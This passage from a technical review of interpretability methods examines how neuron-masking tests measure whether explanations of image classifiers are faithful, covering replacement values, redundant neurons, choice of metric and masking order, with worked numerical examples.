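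A classifier mistook a picture of a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation mentioned fire, lava flows and a bright red glow. Sammani and Deligiannis infer that the picture's colour confused the classifier. They may be right, but anyone who knew only the word "volcano" could also have written about fire and lava. Masking neurons that respond to red would test this inference directly.

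Sammani and Deligiannis also tested faithfulness by using CLIP to score how well each explanation matched the picture. For a ResNet50, their method scored 30.6 and NLX-GPT scored 28.5. Some of this lead arises because their method writes several explanations and keeps the one with the best CLIP score. They also generated a new picture from each explanation and checked whether it produced similar features in the classifier. This test is more relevant to faithfulness, but the results were nearly equal, at 0.708 for their method and 0.703 for NLX-GPT. For DINOv2, a classifier with a different structure, NLX-GPT led by 0.362 to 0.314. Sammani and Deligiannis consider this measure a poor guide because it compares only the direction of the features, not their size.

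Their method would be a useful comparison in the masking test because it has access to the classifier but does not use MILAN's labels. If it did much better than the captioning model, access to the classifier would be the likely reason. If the pipeline still did much better than their method, shared wording would be a plausible reason. FaithTrace, which selects phrases by their effect on the logit, could serve the same purpose.

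*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that combine pictures and text, such as one that identifies offensive memes. GPT-2 writes the explanation, starting from the classifier's internal representation. It learns from human-written explanations, but during training a copy of the classifier's final layers must also reach the original's answer from GPT-2's output. At each training step, the researchers overwrite a random 20% of the neurons in both the original layers and the copy with values from another input, and train the two to keep giving the same answers.

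*CAuSE* tested faithfulness by altering the classifier's internal representation until the classifier changed its answer, then checking whether the explanation system changed its answer in the same way. The score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the system produced a usable answer. On one dataset, the score rose from 43 to 76 out of 100 with the additional training. *CAuSE* had the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

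However, this test compares answers, and two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. When a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether there was a storm, *CAuSE* produced the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see this as evidence of a shortcut, but matching the classifier's "yes" does not show that the classifier relied on the photograph being black and white. Adding colour to the photograph and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

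Researchers can also check the claims in an explanation one at a time, without a reader. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. A scoring method divides the credit for each prediction among the patient's medical tests, and a language model turns the scores into a report. Kamalov hid some test results for 307 people with complete records, then restored them to check what the reports claimed about the missing tests. Claims about whether an extra test would change the prediction were right 27% to 41% of the time. When a program checked these claims against the prediction model and had the language model correct them, accuracy rose to 69% for freely available language models and 99.9% for a commercial one.

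The scoring method and the language models both introduced errors. The scoring method gave 12% to 23% of the credit to tests whose results the model had never received, and reports were more likely to cite missing tests as evidence when this share was higher. The language models could also misreport accurate scores. A similar check on the pipeline would take each statement in an explanation, mask the neurons it was based on and record the effect. This would show which statements were wrong, whereas masking five neurons chosen by a reader gives only one result for the whole explanation.

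## What masking a neuron does inside the network

A researcher masks a neuron by putting some value in place of its output, and the later layers process that value like any other. The masking test assumes that this removes the neuron's contribution to the prediction and changes nothing else. However, the drop in the prediction's probability also depends on the replacement value, the layer, and whether other neurons carry the same information.

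### Four replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices. Zero masking sets the output to zero. Mean masking sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample masking copies the value it had for another input, chosen at random. Li and Janson add a method of their own, optimal masking, which uses the constant that disturbs the network's predictions least:

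$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(X; a),\, f(X)\big)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the network's normal prediction for input $X$, $f(X; a)$ is its prediction with the masked part fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps.

The water neuron from the earlier example averaged 2.0 on the lake photograph and had a weight of 0.5 for "lakeside". If the other logits stay the same, these replacements give very different results:

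| Masking | New value | Probability of "lakeside" (0.62 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.38 |
| Mean over all pictures | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Mean over lake pictures only | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Resample, from a desert | 0 | 0.38 |
| Resample, from the open sea | 3.0 | 0.73 |

Masking with the value from the open sea raises the probability, so anyone who uses resampling has to repeat it many times and average the results. The effect of mean masking depends on which pictures are averaged. An average over lake pictures, for example, leaves most of the evidence for a lake in place.

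Optimal masking also needs many pictures. The best constant for a single picture would be the neuron's own output on that picture, so masking would have no effect.

### Deleted information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a value can damage a prediction. The replacement can delete what the original value conveyed about the input, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If its water map is set to zero, the network might process the lake photograph as if it showed a dry valley. Or it might receive a combination it never met in training, such as a shoreline and reflections without water, and respond unpredictably.

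Only the damage from deletion measures what the neuron contributed. Zero, mean, resample and optimal masking all delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the picture being classified. The optimal constant does the least damage, and Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that must come from spoofing. Even the optimal constant may spoof a little, since there may be no value that later layers treat as "no information".

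They measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal masking did 11.1% as much damage as zero masking, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean masking. By their reasoning, spoofing caused most of the damage from zero masking in this test.

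Zero masking also changed the components' order of importance, which is worse for a test that compares explanations. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with the value it takes when only the names in the sentence are changed. The ranking under optimal masking had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for mean masking and 0.590 for zero masking.

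These figures probably overstate the problem for an image classifier. Li and Janson masked attention heads and whole blocks of the language model, whose outputs can be positive or negative and don't default to zero. A ResNet18 neuron outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent, so the later layers have often received that value.

### Zero compared with the average

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) supports this with experiments on convolutional networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers masked growing numbers of neurons, setting them either to zero or to their average activation at each position. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments.

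A likely reason for this is that an average map is a faint signal spread over the whole picture, which a neuron that detects a specific pattern would rarely produce. Morcos and colleagues warn that a value far outside a neuron's usual range would probably reduce performance drastically. The average is well inside that range but may still be an unusual output.

The result does not hold for every network. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also used zero, but in a few cases their networks were slightly more robust to replacement with the mean than with zero. Their networks had no convolutional filters, so each neuron had a single output instead of a map. No replacement value is always the mildest, so a careful experiment would report results for at least two.

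More recent evidence comes from masking inputs. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, ranked explanation methods for pictures, sound and recordings of brain activity. They replaced the masked features with zeros, with values filled in from neighbouring features, or with values from a version of the input that an algorithm had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. For pictures, Grad-CAM ranked as the most faithful method with the first two replacements and SmoothGrad-CAM++ with the third. In all six domains they tested, the third replacement gave a different top-ranked method from the other two.

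Hsieh and colleagues also describe a way to check the masking itself for bias. If the features are ranked at random, masking from the top of the list should do as much damage on average as masking from the bottom, so a gap between the two indicates bias. Their altered copies generally produced the smallest gap. But the algorithm chose these copies to push the classifier towards an error, so they don't remove information neutrally.

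The 2024 experiment presumably used the same masking value for all three explanation methods, so an artefact that affected every neuron equally could not explain the pipeline's lead. But zeroing disturbs a strongly active neuron more than a weakly active one. Neurons with high relevance scores tend to be strongly active, and the pipeline's text directed readers to exactly those neurons. Some of the 0.34 drop could therefore be spoofing that affected the baselines much less. Spoofing is unlikely to account for the entire gap between 0.34 and 0.06, but only a second run with another masking value could show how much of the gap it explains.

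Zeroing also cannot show when a neuron's inactivity affected the classification. Suppose a caption mentions boats, and the reader picks a boat neuron that detected no boats in the photograph. Its output is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing. That is usually the right result. But a classifier may score "lakeside" above "seashore" partly because a sand neuron detected no sand, and zeroing that neuron would not reveal this. Mean masking would, because it would raise the neuron's output from zero to its average.

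### Where the zero goes

Setting a neuron to zero can mean several things in ResNet18. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) masked a neuron by setting its weights and constant to zero in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In ResNet18, a rescaling step called batch normalization follows each convolution and adds its own constant, so a filter whose weights are all zero can still pass on a map with the same positive value everywhere. Setting the map to zero after the rescaling avoids this.

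The shortcut connections cause a bigger difference. Each of the last 512 maps is the sum of the final convolution's output and the values the shortcut carried past it. Suppose the water map averages 2.0, with 1.2 from the convolution and 0.8 from the shortcut. Masking the filter inside the block removes only the 1.2 and lowers the "lakeside" logit by 0.6, while masking the map after the addition removes the full 2.0 and lowers the logit by 1.0.

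### The last layer repeats the relevance score

After that addition, the network averages each map, and the logit $z_c$ is the sum of these averages times their weights, plus the constant $b_c$. Setting map $i$ to zero therefore changes the logit to

$$z_c' = z_c - w_{ci}\,\bar a_i$$

The logit falls by activation times weight. The basic relevance rule divides the logit among the same neurons in proportion to the same product:

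$$R_i = \frac{w_{ci}\,\bar a_i}{\sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar a_k}\; z_c$$

If the constant $b_c$ is zero, the sum in the denominator equals $z_c$ and the two cancel, which leaves $R_i = w_{ci}\,\bar a_i$. The relevance score then equals the amount by which masking lowers the logit.

A nonzero constant makes little difference. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the documentation for another software package, gives a version of the rule that includes the constant in the denominator, which keeps the equality exact. If the denominator leaves out the constant, every score changes by the same factor. For example, if the logit is 5.0 and the constant is 0.5, the water neuron's score is 1.11 instead of 1.0 and the sky neuron's is 0.33 instead of 0.3, so their order stays the same.

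If the researchers zeroed neurons in this layer, masking could hardly have contradicted the relevance scores. The rule defines the scores so that zeroing the five highest-scoring neurons lowers the logit more than zeroing any other five. A large drop after masking them would therefore show little more than that the scores were calculated correctly.

The change in probability is a little harder to predict than the change in the logit, because masking also changes the logits of other classes. Suppose "lakeside" has a probability of 0.62 and the only other class, "seashore", has 0.38. A neuron that adds 1.0 to both logits has a high relevance score for "lakeside", but masking it lowers both equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Another neuron adds only 0.3 to "lakeside" but subtracts 0.4 from "seashore". Masking that one lowers "lakeside" to 0.45, and the prediction flips. Masking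 the highest-scoring neurons will therefore usually cause large drops in probability, but not always the largest.

In the last layer, the test can still check whether the explanation leads the reader to the high-scoring neurons. GPT-4 may have left out an important label, or the reader may have matched a phrase to the wrong neuron, and either mistake would reduce the drop caused by masking. The pipeline's advantage over the baselines in this layer would show that its text helped readers find high-scoring neurons, but it would not be independent evidence that relevance propagation had scored the neurons correctly.

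Mean masking would be a more independent check, because it lowers the logit by $w_{ci}(\bar a_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the neuron's average over all pictures. A neuron for a common texture might average 4.0 on nearly every picture and have a weight of 0.5 for "lakeside". Its relevance score would be 2.0, twice the water neuron's, yet mean masking would hardly change the logit. The texture supports "lakeside" about equally in nearly every picture, including those of wall clocks, so someone who asks why the network chose "lakeside" for this photograph probably wants to hear about the water instead.

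### Which layer the 2024 experiment used

Besides the mention of "the last layer" in GPT-4's prompt, the paper by Wojciechowski and colleagues contains some indirect but inconclusive evidence that the neurons came from the last layer. They labelled their neurons with MILAN's original implementation. Hernandez and colleagues had used MILAN on 1,024 neurons in their own ResNet18, which matches the number of maps after the first layer and at the end of each of the four groups (64 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512). The 2024 list may well have come from the same five places, or only from the final 512 maps.

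The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the average score is eight times as high in an early layer of 64 neurons as in the last layer of 512. If the researchers had ranked all the layers together, early neurons would probably have filled much of the top ten. The published explanations suggest that the neurons came from late layers instead. They include aquatic life, clocks, shelves and books, and Bau and colleagues found most detectors of whole objects in the last convolutional layers of their scene classifier. Labels for colours and simple shapes are only weak evidence against this, since 8 of the concepts Bau and colleagues matched to neurons in the final layer were colours.

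The exact relevance rule is uncertain too. The appendix gives the basic formula, but Wojciechowski and colleagues calculated the scores with Captum, a software library. According to its *LRP* documentation page, Captum applies a preset rule to each type of layer unless the user chooses another, and the researchers do not mention doing so. Captum also divides the scores by the network's output so that they add up to one.

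In the last layer, these variants of the relevance rule would not affect the ranking. Dividing by the output, or adding a small constant to the denominator, changes every neuron's score by the same factor. A rule that counts only positive contributions keeps the order among the neurons that have them. The variants can produce different top tens only in earlier layers, where relevance reaches a neuron through many paths with different denominators. If the experiment did use the last layer, the doubts about relevance rules matter much less, but the support that masking gives to the scores also matters much less.

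### Neurons that back each other up

In an earlier layer, masking and relevance can both miss an important neuron. Suppose two neurons respond to water, and each has an output of 1 for the lake photograph. A later neuron detects the absence of water, with the output

$$n = \max(0,\; 1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

and it has a weight of −2 for "lakeside". Because there is water, $n$ is zero. If someone masks the first water neuron, the second keeps $n$ at zero and the prediction stays the same. The same happens if they mask only the second. If they mask both, $n$ rises to 1, the "lakeside" logit falls by 2, and the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.18.

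The relevance scores would also be wrong here. Since $n$ is zero, it contributes nothing to the logit and receives no relevance to pass back, so neither water neuron gets credit through $n$. The scores would agree with the effect of masking single neurons, and a researcher who compared the two might conclude that the network had ignored the water.

The result of the masking test would depend on which neurons the reader picked. A reader who masked the neuron labelled "water" and then the one labelled "the ocean" would see no change after the first and a steep fall after the second. A reader who masked only "water" would give the explanation a score of zero, even though it had named the right reason.

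A later neuron may instead respond only when two earlier ones are both active. Masking either one then removes the whole effect, and also masking the other adds nothing. The masking curve falls when the first neuron is masked and then stays flat, as it did for the baselines in 2024. In the last layer, neither arrangement can hide a neuron's effect on the logit, because the contributions are added together.

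This kind of backup is common enough that researchers plan for it. Amjad and colleagues masked progressively larger groups of neurons because masking a single neuron often had a negligible effect. Masking a group often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each neuron alone. Bau and colleagues found that some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one neuron in the same layer, so a list of labeled neurons may well include several that can stand in for one another.

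Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage it too by switching off a random share of neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks with dropout rates between 10% and 30% and found that the networks lost very little accuracy until the share of masked neurons exceeded the rate used in training. They suggest that a network could withstand dropout by copying information into just enough neurons. Masking five neurons might not change such a network's prediction much, even if the explanation had named them all correctly.

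### What masking has shown in image classifiers

The main masking experiments on image classifiers date from 2018 to 2022 and began with doubts about whether neurons that respond to one thing matter at all. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each neuron was for a single class, then masked it and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective neurons mattered less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers. They concluded that methods that interpret networks through highly selective neurons might be misleading.

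In the same experiments, among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures withstood masking better than the five that did worst. The 2024 classifier, a ResNet18 with an accuracy of only 41.4%, may therefore be easier to disrupt than a well-trained one. That depends on why its accuracy was low, since the pattern concerns networks that fit their training pictures and then fail on new ones.

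Zhou and colleagues answered the doubts later in 2018 by measuring accuracy for each class separately. In AlexNet, an older network that they trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, they masked a single neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Masking a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Large losses in a few classes barely change an average over 365, so these findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues.

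They also masked neurons in groups, each time adding the one that did the most damage to a chosen class. Masking five neurons reduced that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and masking ten reduced it by more than 40, while random neurons made a negligible difference. This is encouraging for the 2024 test, which also allowed up to five, because masking the right five neurons can seriously damage one class and five picked at random are unlikely to do so.

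Amjad and colleagues found another reason why selectivity had looked unimportant. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from masking. Within a single layer, selective neurons tended to matter more, at least in networks that turn negative totals into zero. Typical selectivity differs so much between layers that the combined ranking mostly reflects which layer each neuron is in. They advise against comparing such measures across layers, and the same caution applies when the masking test uses a list of neurons from several layers.

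Bau and colleagues also ran the reverse test on their scene classifier, keeping the important neurons and masking the rest. Masking the 20 most important of 512 neurons had reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes almost to chance. Masking the other 492 instead reduced it only from the intact network's 81.4% to 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, masking the top 20 reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while masking everything else in the layer reduced it by only 3.6 points.

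The neurons were ranked on training pictures and the damage was measured on different ones, so the result is not due to picking neurons that happened to matter for the test pictures. When only 20 neurons were kept, accuracy over all classes dropped to 2.1%, compared with 0.27% for guessing. Those 20 neurons could separate ski resorts from everything else, which is easier than choosing among 365 scenes.

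They also found that neurons that mattered to many classes matched nameable concepts best, while neurons important to only one class or none were harder to interpret. This makes it harder to explain a network's decisions using labels. A reader can easily find the neuron for "snow", but it probably supports several winter scenes. The network's ability to tell a ski resort from a snowy village may depend on a neuron whose label hardly anyone would choose.

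In these experiments the researchers chose neurons by measuring their effect. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues instead chose neurons by their MILAN labels, which is closer to the 2024 test. They masked neurons in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, 2% at a time, in an order set by the wording of the labels, and compared the results with those from five random orders. Masking neurons whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions did more damage than masking random ones. The damage was less than random when the labels combined very different words, such as dog faces and cupcakes.

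A neuron's layer, rather than the wording of its label, might produce much of this difference. Labels with adjectives were most common in early layers, and labels with very different words were most common in later ones. Morcos and colleagues found that masking early layers did more damage in all three kinds of network they tested. Comparing neurons only with others from the same layer would have settled the question.

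Their second experiment, which leaves less room for other explanations, used the ResNet18 trained on pictures with the class name printed in a corner. They tested it on 1,000 new pictures, each with a randomly chosen and usually wrong class name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text. They then took the neurons whose labels mentioned text, words or letters and masked them one after another, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary validation pictures. With 13 of them masked, accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 4.9 percentage points.

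Masking usually makes a classifier worse, so general damage is unlikely to explain the improvement. The order of masking does not explain it either, because applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their labels, gained less than one point. Masking these neurons had the effect expected from their labels. This is the best evidence from these experiments that masking neurons chosen by label can remove a specific influence on the prediction.

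Masking recovered less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text, even though the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop masking. When they chose the stopping point without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. MILAN had labelled 300 neurons as responding to text, so masking 13 may have left many others with the same function.

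## What a probability drop, a class flip and the masking order show

The masking test assumes that a larger effect means the classifier relies more on the masked neuron. Even when masking removes exactly what the neuron contributed, the size of the effect also depends on how sure the classifier was beforehand and on which output value the researchers compare.

### Equal evidence, unequal effects

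Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "lakeside" and "seashore". The probability of "lakeside" then depends only on the margin $m$, which is its logit minus the logit of "seashore":

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The margin is 4.6 in one photograph, which gives a probability of 0.99, and 1.0 in another, which gives 0.73. Masking the water neuron lowers the margin by 2.3 in both. The first probability falls by 0.08 to 0.91, while the second falls by 0.52 to 0.21 and the prediction flips to "seashore". The probability drops differ even though the neuron contributed the same amount to the margin in both photographs.

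With more than two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class take the place of the margin:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}$$

For a single picture, probability and log-odds always agree on which of two maskings had the larger effect, but their averages over several pictures may not, as this invented comparison of two explanations shows.

| | Picture at 0.99 | Picture at 0.73 | Mean loss of log-odds | Mean probability drop | Flip rate |
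|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | loses 4.0, falls to 0.64 | loses 0.5, falls to 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Explanation B | loses 0.5, falls to 0.98 | loses 2.3, falls to 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

A's reader found more of the evidence, but B scores better on both measures that Wojciechowski and colleagues used. Such a reversal is unlikely with a gap as wide as theirs, 0.34 against 0.06. Still, their figures suggest that the few flips with the captions of Show, Attend and Tell came mainly from pictures where the classifier was already unsure. If the pictures that kept their class lost no probability on average, the flipped ones lost an average of about 0.3 with those captions and about 0.5 with the pipeline's texts.

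### Four measures on the same pictures

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* contains a real example of this problem. The classifier distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, rewrote its late activations as combinations of 8,192 features, of which only a few should be active at once. For each of eight hand-picked features, the experiment used the 50 places in the test pictures where the feature was most active, and blurred the area around each one. These are the results for three of them:

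| Feature | Margin drop | Probability drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 5.69 | 0.14 | 4% |
| Landing gear of the Dash 8 | 5.40 | 0.43 | 24% |
| Fairings under the wings | 6.29 | 0.59 | 54% |

The margin drops for the two landing gears are nearly equal, but the flip rates differ by a factor of six. Most likely, the classifier gave the 737s a very high probability to begin with. When the blur covered only one small patch, their margin fell by 1.395 and their probability by 0.002. If all the pictures were alike and only two classes mattered, those drops would imply a starting probability of about 0.9993.

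In the same experiment, setting each feature to zero inside the network lowered the margin by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.001 for a random feature, but changed the probability by less than 0.001 and never flipped the predicted class. A researcher using only the two measures from 2024 would have found no difference between the chosen features and random ones. A flip rate of zero therefore shows only that a feature did not decide the outcome by itself, and the network may still have used it.

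The logit can move in the opposite direction from the other measures. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, construct an example with three classes and two inputs. The larger input adds 2 to the logit of the predicted class and about 2.45 and 2.24 to the logits of the other two classes. The smaller input adds 1 to the logit of the predicted class and nothing to the others. The probabilities below follow from their numbers.

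| | Nothing masked | Larger input masked | Smaller input masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted class | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Margin over the strongest rival | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Class flip | | no | yes |

Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should measure a class's score instead of accuracy, since most explanation methods describe only one class's score. Their argument also counts against using the probability drop, because masking the larger contributor makes the class more probable.

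The choice of measure should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. Relevance propagation divides up the logit of a single class, so the logit drop is the fairest check of its scores. Someone who asks why the classifier chose "lakeside" usually wants to know why it didn't choose "seashore", and the margin fits that question better. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) ranks concepts by their effect on the margin between two particular classes, such as beagle and foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting concepts in this order changed the margin more than deleting them in a random order. Some of the concepts supported both classes, so they could have a large effect on either logit but little effect on the margin.

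### Large effects that explain little

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built classifiers in which every logit is exactly the sum of contributions from thousands of learned concepts. They deleted the concepts from most to least important and measured how quickly the logit and the accuracy fell. All the rankings they compared used the same concepts, so differences in the results came only from the order of deletion. On 400 pictures from 50 classes, ranking by the exact contributions made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than ranking by two older importance measures.

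In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts hold an average that the network needs to reconstruct any picture. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and their ranking was still the best.

The network clearly relied on the always-active concepts, but they are no more a reason for "school bus" than for "lakeside". An always-active neuron could also give an explanation a high score in the masking test. To check, researchers could mask the reader's neurons in pictures of other classes. If masking the "lakeside" neurons also ruined the predictions for wall clocks and trombones, the drop in the "lakeside" probability would reflect general damage more than the loss of evidence for a lake.

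### What the order adds

Masking the same five neurons in any order leaves the network in the same final state, so the order can affect only the intermediate steps. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) shows this in a network that divides a picture into parts and gives each an attention weight. Removing the part with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random part. With all the parts removed, the drop was about 0.40 for every order, because constants inside the network still produced some output. The evidence for the ranking is how much the drops differ between orders before that point.

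Readers of rival explanations pick different neurons to mask, so their probability curves can end at different values. The probability after masking five neurons shows how influential the chosen set was, and the shape of the curve up to that point shows whether the reader put the most influential neurons first. A curve that keeps falling, as the pipeline's did in 2024, suggests that the later choices were informed too.

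However, the steps are not the separate effects of the neurons. The effect of the third neuron is

$$p_c(x; M_2) - p_c(x; M_3)$$

and it depends on the two already masked. This is true even in the simplest network. Suppose three neurons each add 2.3 to the log-odds of a prediction that starts at 0.99. Masking them one after another takes the probability to 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the drops are 0.08, 0.41 and 0.41. It looks as if the reader began with the least important neuron, although all three are equal. Plotting log-odds would show three equal steps.

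For the same reason, good first choices can make later ones look better than they are. Once masking two well-chosen neurons has brought a prediction close to 0.5, masking even a weak third one may flip it. Researchers could test for this by keeping the reader's first two choices and replacing the rest with random neurons from the list. If the curve fell just as far, the reader's later choices would have been no better than random.

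A curve may also level off even when the ranking is good. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) expresses each of CLIP's class scores as a sum of contributions from 4,751 named concepts, such as "a red head". The researchers subtracted the largest contributions for 5,000 pictures.

| Concepts removed | Predictions flipped | Average fall in the logit |
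|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.0306 |
| 3 | 9.9% | 0.0816 |
| 5 | 13.2% | 0.1263 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 0.2256 |
| 10 at random | 1.4% | near 0 |

Removing ten concepts lowered the logit 7.4 times as much as removing one, but flipped only 2.9 times as many predictions, probably because the first few removals had already flipped the close decisions. Removing the ten concepts that contributed most still left 83% of predictions unchanged, because the evidence was spread across many concepts (the median image had 190 active ones).

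These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The logit drop is the sum of the shares removed, so it was bound to grow. Ten random concepts would usually include at most one active concept, which makes them a weak baseline. The test also removed concepts from the translated scores, not inside CLIP, although both gave the same predicted class for 93% of pictures from the collection used in this test.

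### The reader's order and two calculated ones

A researcher can rank neurons without a reader by masking each one alone and sorting them by effect. Suppose masking neuron A lowers the probability by 0.20, masking B by 0.18 and masking C by 0.12. If A and B work only through a later neuron that needs both, masking the two together might lower it by just 0.22, while masking A and C lowers it by 0.33. A greedy ranking measures the remaining neurons again after each masking, so it would choose A, then C, then B.

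Greedy ranking still misses two neurons that back each other up, because masking either one has little effect until the other is masked too. Only a search through combinations is sure to find them. For a layer of 512 neurons, ranking by single effects takes 512 runs of the classifier per picture, choosing five neurons greedily takes 2,550, and trying every set of five would take about 288 billion.

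A reader orders the neurons from the pipeline's text, which does not mention how strongly each one contributed. A reader who puts water before mountains may only be following the order of the sentences or their own idea of a lake. It would therefore be unfair to call an explanation unfaithful because its reader's order differs from the greedy order.

Møller and colleagues define the best ranking as the one with the best area under the curve. Checking how close the reader's order came to that takes little compute. Five neurons have 120 possible orders but only 31 non-empty subsets, so 31 runs per picture are enough to calculate every curve and compare the reader's with the rest. The published 2024 curves combine the effect of which neurons were chosen with the effect of their order, and this check would separate the two.

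A steep curve can also result from how the masking is done. In an experiment by Wang and Wang, removing random pixels initially lowered a classifier's score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random pixels are scattered, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form connected patches, and scattered holes seem to disrupt the network more. Removing random pixels from within Grad-CAM's top region lowered the score faster than either, so both location and scattering mattered. Masking a list of neurons from several layers might cause a similar problem.

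Small differences between curves may also disappear when the network is retrained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* gives scores for three copies of one convolutional network, each trained from a different random start. Their heat maps scored 0.485, 0.486 and 0.512. That spread of 0.027 is larger than the 0.012 gap between heat map and random order in the one copy where both were measured. For a vision transformer, the heat map scored 0.221 and random order 0.480, while heat-map scores across three copies ranged only from 0.188 to 0.223. The 2024 gap is also large, but it comes from a single trained network.

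### Needed neurons and sufficient ones

Masking the neurons an explanation names tests whether they were necessary for the decision, while masking all the other neurons tests whether the named ones were sufficient. The results can differ. When two neurons each provide enough evidence for "lakeside", either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, but if a later neuron responds only when both are active, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

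*NeurFlow* includes both tests. Its algorithm starts from the output for a class, finds the neurons in the layer below that contribute most to it, and repeats the search layer by layer. The researchers chose 4, 8 or 16 neurons for each neuron above and ran the tests on 50 classes with ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Masking the chosen neurons reduced accuracy more than masking equally many random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while random masking had very little effect. Keeping only the chosen neurons preserved far more accuracy than keeping random ones, though the results were less stable with 4 or 8 than with 16. With 20 or 24, tested on ten classes, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

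Besides these results for whole classes, the researchers examined individual mistakes. ResNet50 had wrongly classified some pictures as "bee", and two groups of neurons seemed responsible, one for pink petals and one for green backgrounds. Masking either group changed the probabilities drastically, and the model no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons changed little. The researchers then looked for the pictures whose "bee" logit fell most when they masked each group, and these did contain petals or green backgrounds. This last step also checks the groups' labels, which the 2024 neuron test could not do.

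Wojciechowski and colleagues report no sufficiency test for neurons. Keeping only five of 512 neurons would probably ruin most predictions, however good the explanation was. The test could still be useful for comparison if the five neurons chosen with the pipeline's text preserved more of the original probability than the five chosen with a caption.

### Neurons the explanation left out

An explanation can pass both tests and still omit an important reason. Suppose a water neuron adds 3.0 to the log-odds of "lakeside", a sky neuron adds 2.0, and a constant subtracts 2.5. The total is 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. An explanation that mentions only the water omits the sky, which contributes two thirds as much. Masking the water neuron lowers the probability to 0.38 and flips the class, so the water was necessary for the decision. Masking the sky neuron instead lowers it only to 0.62,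 so the water was also sufficient for "lakeside".

The fall from 0.92 to 0.62 shows that the explanation is missing something, but a flip rate would not register it. In a real layer, the test would mask about 500 unnamed neurons together, so the fall also would not show which of them mattered. Researchers have to mask unnamed neurons individually or in small groups to find the sky neuron. Some unnamed neurons may back up the named ones, so the search is worth repeating with the named neurons already masked. For the 2024 pipeline, the obvious neurons to start with are those in the top ten whose labels GPT-4 left out of the text.

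*NeurFlow* checked for omissions by adding 50% more neurons to the 16 it had kept, choosing those that another method, NeuronMCT, ranked highest. The additions hardly improved accuracy on ResNet50 but improved it by 25% at one layer of GoogLeNet. *NeurFlow* concludes that its selection is complete when it is large enough.

That goes a little further than the evidence. When the network already performs well with the chosen neurons, adding more can't improve its performance much, even if the full network normally uses them too. The two methods also select many of the same neurons, with an overlap score of 0.72 on ResNet50 and 0.79 on GoogLeNet, where 1 would mean identical selections. They may therefore overlook the same neurons.

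### With and without a human reader

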